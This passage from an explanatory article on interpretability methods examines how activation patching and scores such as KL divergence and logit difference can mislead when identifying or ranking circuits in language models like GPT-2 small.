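The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that takes an input $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. With an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally, changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network's output never uses the first value, and the second is always 0 in normal use, so the patch only appears to locate where the network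 stores its input.

The other rows of the table show that patching the direction is misleading in GPT-2 small. Patching the whole perceptron doesn't weaken the right answer at all, and removing the unreadable part of the direction cuts its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A researcher who relied on accuracy would have ignored the direction patch, but only because it was too weak to change most answers. A stronger patch of the same kind could change them and still be misleading.

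Counting wrong predictions remains useful alongside the average, because a patch can remove more than 100% of the average logit difference without making the model predict the wrong name on most prompts. Makelov and colleagues interpret a value above 100% as meaning that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. But another direction they tested removed 111.5% of the logit difference, and the model predicted the wrong name in only 45.1% of cases. Either a few prompts with large changes raised the average, or a token other than the two names sometimes ranked first.

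### Do three scores protect against a wrong choice?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether standard scores can be used to pick the better of two circuits. Four of their 14 tasks involve circuits that earlier studies found in pre-trained models, including the circuits for indirect objects and later years. The other ten use small models built to carry out a known computation. The researchers swapped components in and out of each known circuit to make alternative circuits of the same size, and ran four automated circuit-finding methods.

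They scored every circuit on 100 prompts while replacing the signals from outside it. One score was the logit difference and another was a difference of probabilities. The third was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution of the model, $p$, with that of the circuit, $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when the model was wrong. For later years, they counted valid answers instead. A score misranks a pair of circuits if it favors the one that does worse on this second test. The rates below are for replacement signals taken from other prompts.

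| Pairs of circuits | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by hand, all 14 tasks | 3.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Found automatically, four pre-trained tasks | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |

No score is clearly the most reliable. Among the automatically found circuits for the four pre-trained tasks, the worse circuit did better on all three scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), counting three kinds of replacement signal. Agreement between the scores is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are calculated from the same altered run of the model. The choice of replacement signal can affect the ranking much more than the choice of formula. For edited circuits on the later-year task, ranking by KL divergence put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order when the signals came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros.

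Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements disturb the components inside the circuit. They selected 100 pairs that KL divergence had misranked on both sets of prompts, and restored some of the intact model's signals. In 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration reversed the wrong preference on both sets. This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the errors. However, the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

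The rates also need some caution. The second test uses a threshold too, so a circuit can match the model's distribution more closely and still give a different answer when two options are nearly tied. With 100 test prompts, a single prompt makes a gap of one percentage point, and only 144 of the 1,354 shared errors had a gap of five points or more, so some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching the model's answers does not prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

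### Must the check and the analysis use the same score?

The check used to select prompts and the analysis of the circuit needn't use the same score, but the check has to cover the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain. Researchers can safely select prompts by top-1 accuracy and then analyse a logit difference, though this narrows the set of prompts. If they select prompts by the logit difference between two tokens, they can't safely claim to explain what the model writes, because a third token may rank first on any of those prompts.

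A circuit that accounts for a logit difference explains the model's preference between two answers. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit for identifying indirect objects accounts for 87% of the logit difference between the two names. To isolate the circuit, they replaced the outputs of attention heads outside it with averages over similar sentences with other names. Those averages can still carry the information that a name should come next, so the 87% result doesn't show that the circuit itself determines this.

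To test a claim about emitted answers, the researcher also needs to run the circuit alone and count how often the right name ranks first among all tokens. If it often doesn't, the tokens ranked above it show what the circuit is missing. The researcher can then repeat the patching with the log of the two names' total probability as the score. This would find components that make a name likely to come next, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

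The same distinction applies to a single component, such as an attention head. If disabling a head halves the logit difference but changes only 4% of the answers, the head contributes much of the model's preference for one name over the other, even though the model would usually write the same name without it.
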